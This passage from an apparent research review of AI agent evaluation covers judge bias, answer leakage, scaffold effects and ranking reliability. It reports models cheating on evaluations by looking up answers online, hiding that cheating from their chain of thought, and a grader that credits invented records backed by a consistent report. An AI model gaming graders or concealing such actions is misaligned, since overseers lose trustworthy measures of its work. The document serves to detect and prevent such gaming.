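A scaffold can also influence a grader who sees only the output. In another experiment, Li showed the same three judges patches by 35 agents, without names, messages or records. The judges' acceptance rate for wrong patches was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half, after allowing for differences in the tasks.

One comparison tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two set-ups, the second with a changed scaffold and higher reasoning effort. According to the tests, the share of bugs solved was 0.4 points lower in the second set-up, which is effectively no change. GPT-5 mini judged the second set-up 8.0 points better, and GPT-6 Sol judged it 9.6 points better. These errors were unusually large, as the average across 20 such comparisons was 3.8 points. Still, an evaluator relying on these judges could credit a scaffold with an improvement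 that the tests don't show, even though the judges never saw the scaffold.

This is probably because stronger agents write more plausible wrong patches. A grader fooled by such a patch isn't rewarding visible effort, and hiding the record can't prevent the mistake.

### A benchmark that a script could pass

It is easier to tell what a grading program rewards than what an AI judge rewards, because anyone can read the program's rules. Zhang and colleagues read the grading rules of ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had built. The agent must download every page of records from a simulated trade-statistics service, retrying failed requests. It must then remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log.

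In the original set-up, the scaffold retried failed requests, fetched the remaining pages, removed the unwanted rows and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few slots in a template, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

The grading program had a separate fault. It never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported. For "robustness", it rewarded the agent for logging a retry. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three prepared submissions that had equally tidy logs: one with no records, one with 2,345 invented records, and one with the 2,345 correct records.

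| Criterion (maximum points) | No records | Invented records | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (30) | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Completeness (15) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robustness (15) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Efficiency (15) | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Data quality (15) | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Observability (10) | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Total, as a fraction of 100 | 0.648 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

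They also kept the records correct and changed only the agent's report, so that it contradicted the records. The score fell by 0.398. Inventing the records behind a consistent report did not lower the score, so this program rewarded the agent's report over the work itself.

The fault affected even their own research. They had predicted that steadily increasing difficulty would hurt agents more than constant difficulty with the same average. Under the original grading program, GPT-5 showed this effect, which was small but statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they graded the same runs against the true records.

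### Why both repairs were needed

Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the grader separately. The new scaffold left the retries, the cleaning and the submission to the model. The new grader compared the submitted records with the true ones using F₁, which combines precision P (the share of submitted rows that are right) and recall R (the share of true rows submitted):

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

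Seven models attempted one task five times under each scaffold, and both graders scored every run. Under the original scaffold, every model averaged 0.987 from the original grader and an F₁ of 1. The table shows their averages under the new scaffold.

| Model | Original grader | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
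| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Repairing only the grader left all seven models tied because the original scaffold had submitted identical data for each of them.

Repairing only the scaffold produced differences, but the original grader misjudged them. It gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions that were entirely wrong. It also scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above GPT-5, although both had submitted perfect records.

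With both repairs, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Four models tied at the top and two at the bottom, so the paper overstates the result when it says the models were fully separated. A larger run with eight models, five tasks and ten attempts at each was more informative. Average F₁ ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-5 at 0.930 and GPT-4o at 0.805.

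Llama's zero reflects a failure to submit records, not an inability to retrieve them. When a scaffold handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama's runs retrieved about 83% of the records. When Llama had to do the whole task itself, it retrieved records but submitted none.

GPT-4o's failures on one task had an even narrower cause. In all 30 further attempts, it first requested page 0, although the service numbered its pages from 1. It succeeded in the 14 attempts where it then tried another page number and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating the request. The interface contributed to these failures because its error message wrongly marked the request as worth retrying.

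### When a score describes the model

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition for claims about a model's capability. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a benchmark claims to measure and D_model the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. A score can describe the model's capability only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

which means that the model must make every decision the benchmark claims to measure. If a benchmark claims to test recovery from errors but its scaffold does the retrying, the evaluator has two options: hand the retries to the model, or report the score as belonging to the model and scaffold together.

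The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The models must also choose differently from one another, their choices must affect the result, and the grader must give higher scores to better work. In one intermediate set-up, the model decided only whether to retry or skip a failed page. No model skipped a page in any of 120 runs, so the scores didn't measure how well the models made that decision, and more runs wouldn't have helped.

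The paper argues formally that the original leaderboard revealed nothing about the models, assuming that the scaffold makes every decision and the grader checks only appearances. The first assumption is enough to produce the ties, since the models stayed tied under the original scaffold even with the new grader. The faulty grader caused a separate problem by misgrading the differences that appeared once the models made the decisions.

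A helpful scaffold is still not a defect in a product. With the original scaffold, every model produced perfect records on the task in the table, so a firm that only wanted the records could have used the cheapest model, or perhaps just the script.

Graders as bad as the original one seem rare. Zhang and colleagues classified the main graders of nine benchmarks and found just one, their own, that checked only form and self-reports. Six checked outcomes. For example, when the researchers corrupted a database entry in a successful τ-bench run, the run's score fell from 1 to 0. But τ-bench doesn't control for scaffold, so they treat its scores as describing the model and scaffold together. Whether model rankings hold across scaffolds is a separate question.

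### What the remedies cost

**Hiding labels** takes almost no effort and removes the bias with the strongest evidence, but it doesn't make the work anonymous. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each picked 20 constraints for a story from a list of 200. A simple classifier could identify the model from its picks 47.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An evaluator should therefore check whether the blinding worked.

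Hiding the agent's prose as well may not help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell real successes from failures that looked like successes. It used AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. On τ²-bench, the best result was 0.640, from a judge that didn't see the closing message. On another benchmark, judges still did badly when they saw only the sequence of tool calls. GPT-4o reached 0.537 even with a checklist stating that an agent that only reads data can't have completed a task that requires changing it.

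**Normalising the format** means putting all work into one template, removing repetition or comparing only outputs of similar length. This makes padding less useful, but it can also hide misconduct and delete part of what the customer is paying for, such as the layout of a report.

Li found that GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench's retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, scored it 17.8 points higher. The shop's policy said that an agent shouldn't call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. Rearranging the turns into a standard format would have brought the judge's scores closer to the benchmark's, but it would also have removed the evidence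 of a real breach. Whether the judge was biased or just stricter depends on whether the score is supposed to cover that rule.

**Scoring against the truth** is the strongest remedy where the truth is available. ComtradeBench can do this because a program generates its records, but a business memo has no answer key. Outcome checks also have flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent could pass 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks by doing nothing. They also had to exclude a ComtradeBench task with 750 records, because repeating them all would have exceeded the models' output limits. The best model's score of 0.127 on that task is weak evidence of its ability to clean data.

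Tests can be wrong as well. Li had another AI model review 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. That model, which could see the human developers' fix, disagreed with the tests on 41 of them.

Combining several judges' verdicts works when the judges err in different directions. On τ-bench, requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation cut the error in comparing the two agents to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. On SWE-bench Verified, where the judges tended to make the same mistakes, a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8-point average for individual judges.

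**Correcting for a known error rate** can make matters worse, because the error rate changes with the agent. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's right patches and 60% of its wrong ones. If the true success rate is p, the judge passes a share q = 0.60 + 0.30p, so the evaluator can recover the true rate as

p = (q − 0.60) / 0.30.

Now suppose a new agent's wrong patches look better and the judge accepts 66% of them. If half of the agent's patches are right, the judge passes 78% of them all, and the formula gives a success rate of 60% instead of the true 50%. The higher acceptance rate adds only 3 points to the pass rate, but dividing by 0.30 turns them into 10. When Li applied this kind of correction to the 20 comparisons of coding agents, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

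Li instead recommends checking a random sample of both agents' current work against the truth and using the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. With 80 tasks checked, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%, so an evaluator who can do the checks gains little from the judge.

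## How information leaks between the model, the scaffold and the grader

Scoring a model's answers against the ground truth works only if the model hasn't already seen it. Leakage is information reaching the model, the grader or the record when the evaluator should have kept it out. It can happen in four directions, and showing the grader more information helps with only some of them.

| What leaks | Would an output-only grader notice? | Would a full-record grader notice? |
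|---|---|---|
| Answers, to the model through the scaffold | No | Yes, if it sees the scaffold's prompt and can compare it with the test tasks |
| Answers, to the model through its tools | No | Usually, if the log captured the lookup |
| The grader's own actions, to the record | No, but its score is unaffected | Probably not, and the leak could mislead it |
| The elicitation, to a blind grader through the output | It may recognise the scaffold without realising that this affects the grade | Yes, but it can see the scaffold anyway |

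### Test tasks in the scaffold's examples

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks. One scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks came from the benchmark's official repository and gave the model worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, the team found that the example file contained tasks from the test and withdrew all of that scaffold's results.

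Kapoor and colleagues found the leak by having GPT-5 search the logs for specified behaviours. The search also found agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card. On three other benchmarks, it found technical obstacles, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. People who checked samples of the flags for three behaviours agreed with 87% to 100% of them. But cheating wasn't one of the three, and the researchers didn't measure how many cases the search missed.

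*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) gives results for nine models that ran under both the scaffold with the leaked examples and another one written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, five models scored higher with the leaky scaffold and four scored lower. GPT-4.1 got 51% with the leaky scaffold and 29% with the other, while DeepSeek V3 got 22% and 38%. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so these scores don't measure the effect of the leak, but they show that a leaky scaffold need not stand out on a leaderboard.

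A grader reading one run at a time could also miss this leak, because the examples look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the other test tasks. Searching the prompts for text from the test before running anything would take less work.

### Answers found with tools

Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which web agents came across the answer to a question from AssistantBench, a set of research tasks. The answers were on the research paper site arXiv or the dataset host Hugging Face. Some agents didn't use them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once saw the answer in the dataset and continued without using it, and GPT-4.1 ignored an answer in a paper's summary. An auditor therefore has to distinguish agents that saw an answer from agents that used it.

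In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied leaks through web search on medical questions. They distinguish three levels: a search returns pages connected with the benchmark, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source, or the agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, their main agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions and got over 95% of those right.

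One shaky estimate is that leaks raised an agent's scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related pages, a gap of 4 points. But it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. On another benchmark, MedQA, the agent did better on questions without such pages (92.8%) than on questions with them (88.0%), the opposite of what leaks alone would cause.

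Blocking the source gives cleaner evidence of leakage because evaluators can run the same questions with and without access to it. *Background*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports that scores fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face.

CAISI also searched its own logs. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded because the agent found a solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded because the agent looked up a later version of the code. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in an accessible configuration file.

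These rates come from 2025 models, and later models have gained more from such leaks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that a set of 300 coding tasks still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes. The software that built the tasks had removed this history for Python projects but not for those in other languages. After the researchers removed it, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model ran only once under each condition, so the smaller drops could be chance, but if the history made no difference, at least one of the eight would probably have scored higher.

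As with the copied fix for the date library, a grader needs the record to notice these lookups. It must still decide which were improper, because developers normally read a project's history. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, recommends checking the date of each commit (a saved change to the code). Commits older than the version the agent received are fair to read, but later ones may contain the fix.

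A commit's date doesn't always show whether it leaks the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when a bug has come back after an earlier repair, an old commit may already contain the answer. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) removed the fix and all later changes from each project, and cancelled any run in which some of this material remained. A later audit of 386 records still found five in which the agent had read an older commit that changed a file involved in the fix. The paper counts these as leaks, whereas FrogNano treats recovering old working code as legitimate.

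Under CAISI's definition, information is contamination if it goes beyond what the agent would have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. This suggests that reading the older commits is fair if the score describes practical bug-fixing, since a real developer would have them. It would be a leak if the score is supposed to show that the model can work out a repair by itself.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

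People who read an agent's record assume that the agent took the actions listed there. Liu found that this was often untrue on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because of how τ-bench's grading program works. To find out what the final database should look like, the program resets the database and carries out the reference actions, which are the steps of a correct solution. It does this in the same environment the agent used, which adds every action to a single list. The leaderboard stored the whole list as the agent's actions, including those the grading program had carried out.

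Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output. Reference actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public records for the airline tasks. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

This leak doesn't change the original score, since the program still compares the right databases, but it can mislead anyone who uses the record later. An AI judge could read one of those 58 records and praise an agent for bookings it never made. A developer could also train a new model on the grader's actions, believing they came from a successful agent.

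Liu replayed the stored actions to check how reliable they were, using records whose reference solution had at least two steps before the conversation ended. The replay reproduced the recorded score 70% of the time. After Liu removed the grader's actions, agreement rose to 92%.

Removing them is harder than cutting off the end of each list. In some runs, the scaffold added a closing message after the grader had finished, which left the reference actions in the middle. Liu's own first audit looked only at the end and missed 73 such runs. (The audit also found many runs that the grader had never scored.)

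Liu recommends labelling every action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's, and replaying the reference solution in a separate environment. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and posted a warning, but the archived records are unchanged.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log include the grader's input, rubric and decision, which helps evaluators find grading errors. But if a second AI judge reads the same log, the first judge's verdict could influence it. The evaluator should therefore be able to filter out the verdict, and the labels would help with that too.

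### Traces of the scaffold in the output

Elicitation can affect a model's grade even when the grader sees only the finished work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* ran the same model, GLM 5.1, in the same agent software with two ways of submitting its patch. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks when it had to write out the patch as text, and 71.2% when it edited the files directly and a program exported the changes. Many of the written patches had wrong line numbers or other formatting errors, so the grading program couldn't apply them. The program recorded these patches as failures and had no information about the scaffold that had caused the errors.

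Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem in AssistantBench. An agent that couldn't find the information was supposed to leave the answer blank, but the scaffold required some text and a separate marker for failure. Claude Opus 4 used the marker and explained what was missing, and the benchmark counted the explanation as an answer.

Human and AI graders can also pick up clues about how the agent worked. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that, in patches that had passed their tests, about 31% of the changed lines were in files that neither the original project nor the human fix contained, such as scripts for reproducing the bug. These scripts show part of the agent's method, and a grader who has seen the output of several scaffolds may recognise which one leaves them behind. Report length and formatting could also reveal which scaffold was used.

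### Asking graders to guess the scaffold

Medical researchers test blinding by asking people which treatment they think a patient received. An evaluator can do the same by showing graders outputs from two scaffolds and making them guess which scaffold produced each one. Bang's blinding index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect guesses. If a share p of forced guesses is correct, the index is

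p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The score is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if every guess is wrong. A grader who is right 70% of the time scores 0.4.

The evaluator should calculate it separately for each scaffold. These invented graders show why.

| Grader | Correct on scaffold A | Correct on scaffold B | Index for A | Index for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often recognises both | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
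| Nearly always guesses A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second grader seems to recognize scaffold A but can't tell the two scaffolds apart. Both patterns occurred in *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, a trial that compared real and sham nerve stimulation. The assessor's index was 0.48 for the real treatment and 0.46 for the sham, which suggests the assessor could tell them apart. The participants' indices were 0.46 and −0.44, because people in both groups tended to think they had received the real treatment.

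Some researchers treat an index between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, as in *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes*, while others accept values up to 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, and an index from a small sample can easily fall on the wrong side of them. If a grader is right about 35 of 50 outputs from one scaffold, the index is 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. With 140 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 0.27 to 0.53.

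The formula also assumes that the grader is choosing between two scaffolds. With four, random guessing would be right 25% of the time and give an index of −0.5. The simplest fix is to test the scaffolds in pairs. If the graders are AI judges, the evaluator should ask for the guesses in a separate session, so that guessing the scaffold doesn't influence the grades.

A high index for both scaffolds shows that the outputs contain clues and that graders can use them when asked. It doesn't show that they did so while grading, or that the clues changed any grade. The clue might be the quality of the work itself. If scaffold A fixes far more bugs than scaffold B, a grader could guess correctly by checking whether each patch works, much as patients may guess they got the real drug because they feel better. The evaluator can test for this by repeating the exercise with outputs that all passed, or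 all failed, the same tests. If the index stays high, the graders must be using something other than whether the patch works.

Grading can also be unfair when the index is low. A grader who makes confident wrong guesses will have a negative index, and those wrong beliefs could still affect the grades. Graders may respond to a style even if they can't connect it with a scaffold. To find out whether clues change the grades, the evaluator has to alter the clues while keeping the rest of the work the same, for example by deleting stray scripts from a random half of the patches.

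### One grader for the output and another for the record

Blinding requires hiding the record, but finding leaks requires reading it. An evaluator can do both by giving the jobs to different graders.

1. Before the run, the evaluator closes the known leaks. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, while its agents in cyber evaluations can install software and visit approved sites. The evaluator has to close every route to the same answer, since an agent that can't search the web may still find the fix in the project's history.
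2. After the run, a program extracts the output and cleans it by the same rules for every scaffold. It removes stray files, names and closing messages, but keeps anything the score is supposed to cover.
3. The first grader scores the cleaned output without seeing the record.
4. The second grader, or auditor, reads the record without changing that score. It notes whether an answer reached the model and whether the model used it.

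The auditor needs the prompts, the actions and the environment's responses, each labeled with its source. Having a reference solution also helps. CAISI's AI reviewers became much more reliable at spotting improper solutions once they had the intended one, particularly on hacking challenges, where they had been flagging legitimate work. The agent must not have access to the reference solution, because that would create a new leak.

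The auditor shouldn't depend on the model to describe its own cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI monitors the models' actions as well as their reasoning, but still treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

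A crude audit can also fail honest runs. When the agent's software can't block two commands for reading a project's history, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) marks a successful run as a failure if its record contains either command. This rule is easy to apply, but it fails an agent that only looked at old commits. The auditor could instead use the rule to find suspicious runs and then check what the agent read.

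The evaluator can report the two results together. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass and the auditor finds that 100 of the passing runs used a leaked answer. Without the leaks, the success rate would be between 50%, if the model failed all 100 of those runs, and 60%, if it passed them all. METR's standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures would give the lower figure.

The auditor's errors widen this range. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the explicit answers in a small set that people had checked, with no false alarms. If the auditor in this example were equally accurate, the 100 cases it found would imply about 120 in total, and the lower limit would fall to 48%. The evaluator can narrow the range by closing the leaks and rerunning the affected tasks, starting with those the auditor flagged.

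## Whether results from different scaffolds can be compared

A score describes one model running in one scaffold, even when the evaluator has closed every leak. Two sound scores from different scaffolds can therefore mislead a reader who compares them.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar games that an agent has to work out by playing. In 2026, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the two models had used different scaffolds and acknowledges that the site had published the comparison too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, the kind Sol had used. Astra was far ahead of Sol either way, but about 37 of the 92 points between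 the published scores came from the different scaffold.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each

Evaluators can run every model in the same scaffold, or they can use the best available elicitation for each.

SWE-bench's full leaderboard accepts any system, but to compare models, its maintainers added a board on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent loop whose only tool is a command line. This board is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified on the benchmark's website.

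Comparing models in the same scaffold works well when the scaffold affects all of them equally. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Claude led by 22 points in both. But comparing Claude in the general-purpose scaffold with GPT-5 in the specialised one would have put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points.

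A shared scaffold is unfair when it suits some models better than others. *Harness-Bench* ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Kimi-K3 came ninth in Claude Code and joint third in OpenCode. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The choice of shared scaffold therefore partly determines the ranking, although GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds.

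Small studies can exaggerate reversals in model rankings between scaffolds. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, one Qwen model ranked first in a scaffold that added a reviewer and last in one where it had to search for the policy. But the test for whether scaffolds affected the models differently gave p = 0.07, which is only suggestive.

One 2026 paper supports the case for using the best elicitation, which is that a shared scaffold may withhold something a model normally has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argues that the official scaffold understated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's scaffold kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

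OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but the later results for Astra support it. The run that scored 99.9% cost $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,000. The Next Web reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider's scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none". A model's score in a shared scaffold that discards its working notes can therefore depend more on the scaffold's memory than on the model's ability.

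The best-elicitation rule has its own biases. One is that it favors the model whose scaffold gets the most attention. For its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, as Starace points out in a study of scaffold effects described below.

A scaffold can also contain its designers' own ideas about how to do the task. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's choice of training data by making it adapt a published method in every round. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize originally kept custom scaffolds off its official leaderboard because people can build their own insight into them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a scaffold hand-crafted for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Keeping a model's reasoning between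 requests is different because it helps with any long task and adds no strategy for a particular game.

The third bias comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a developer tries seven scaffolds that are equally good for a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Random errors can be larger on a small benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench scores differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, which is four tasks out of 15. Rerunning one of the same set-ups changed its score by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867.

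An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. When Harness-Bench did this, giving each model its own scaffold lost nearly all its advantage. Compared with using one scaffold for all ten models, it changed average scores by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A well-chosen shared scaffold would therefore have lowered these models' results only slightly, though a bad choice such as Goose would have lowered Qwen's severely.

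Evaluators can't assume that a developer's own scaffold is the best one for its models. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, all three of OpenAI's models scored about 2 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex. The best scaffold for a model can also depend on the tasks. Kimi-K3 scored 5 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex on Harness-Bench's general tasks, but *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that it consistently did better in Claude Code on scientific work.

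### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, who have to browse the web, read files and run code to answer them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The hypotheses and the design were fixed before the data came in. The scaffolds were:

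- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles and the rater decides whether the work needs revision;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

The same program, GAIA's own scorer, graded every answer. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

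| Model | Level 1, errors excluded | Level 2, errors excluded | Level 2, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The errors came from a fault in Anthropic's interface and mostly interrupted attempts that used the two planning scaffolds. The headline result is that Opus scored 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater (84%) than with ReAct (56%). That difference is accurate only if the interrupted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. If they would all have failed, the difference is 14 points. The true difference is probably somewhere in between.

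The comparison with ReAct is also confounded by tools. Starace's ReAct scaffold had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two, so the 28-point difference combines the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus gained almost equally from both. Gemini's results are cleaner evidence that structure matters, since it scored 75.2% on Level 2 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% with planner-then-executor.

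Which model scored best also depended on the scaffold. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 got about 76% and Gemini about 69% with ReAct, but with planner-then-executor, Gemini got 86% and GPT-5.5 got 82%. With only 86 questions, either lead could be due to chance, but a team that ran just one of these scaffolds could easily have reported that one model was better.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held at Level 1 but failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest difference between scaffolds of all. Harness-Bench, which tested more models and scaffolds, found that stronger models tended to vary less. Starace also switched off extended reasoning to save money, which may have made planning scaffolds more useful than usual. So it isn't clear whether the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve.

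### How reliably a benchmark ranks models

Hardy and colleagues asked how much a ranking of models would change if the tasks and scaffolds changed. They used 29,923 runs from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They checked some results on a second collection that draws tasks from many more benchmarks.

Each run passes or fails. The paper's statistical model treats the log-odds of a pass as the sum of effects for task difficulty, model strength, scaffold strength, and each pairing of task, model, and scaffold. The model–scaffold effect reflects how well the two work together, like the 7 points that model A gained in the earlier example. A variance component measures how widely one kind of effect varies. If every model were equally strong, the variance component for models would be zero, and no evaluation could rank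 them.

The formula for the reliability of a model ranking, with the task noise written out in full, is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(match)/n + σ²(model–task)/t + σ²(residual)/(n × t)],

where n is the number of scaffolds, t is the number of tasks and σ²(match) is the model–scaffold variance. The residual covers chance variation between runs and anything else the other effects don't explain. Its variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, by the use of log-odds. Task difficulty and scaffold strength don't appear, because they affect all models equally if every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

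Suppose the variances are 1 for models, 0.5 for the match with the scaffold and 1 for the match with the task. An evaluation with 50 tasks and one scaffold has a reliability of

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/50 + 3.29/50) = 0.63.

The table compares other ways to run the same evaluation.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
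| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |

With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks are used. Spreading about 50 runs over three scaffolds gives higher reliability than 1,000 runs on one.

By the same reasoning, giving each model a different scaffold makes the results less reliable. The strengths of the scaffolds no longer cancel, so their variance adds to the noise. If that variance is also 0.5, the reliability of the first design drops from 0.63 to 0.48 at most. This assumes that models get their scaffolds at random. Carefully tuning the scaffold for every model should reduce reliability less.

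Hardy and colleagues' estimates for real benchmarks follow the pattern of the invented example. These are four of the nine.

| Benchmark | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking model–scaffold systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

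Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, on τ-bench. A buyer choosing among the listed systems can therefore trust their ranking, but a claim that one underlying model is better than another has much weaker support.

The individual figures are rough, because HAL used only two or three scaffolds per benchmark and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably two different scaffolds would rank the same models. For Online-Mind2Web, the reliability was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Most benchmarks paired a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one, and more similar scaffolds would probably agree better. The reliability also depends on which models are compared, since nearly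 equal models are hard to rank with any benchmark.

However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of the agents stayed stable although their absolute scores did not carry over from one scaffold to another.

Hardy and colleagues also found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change the ranking, but it can push every model below a threshold. This matters for any rule that requires a developer to act once a model scores above a fixed level.

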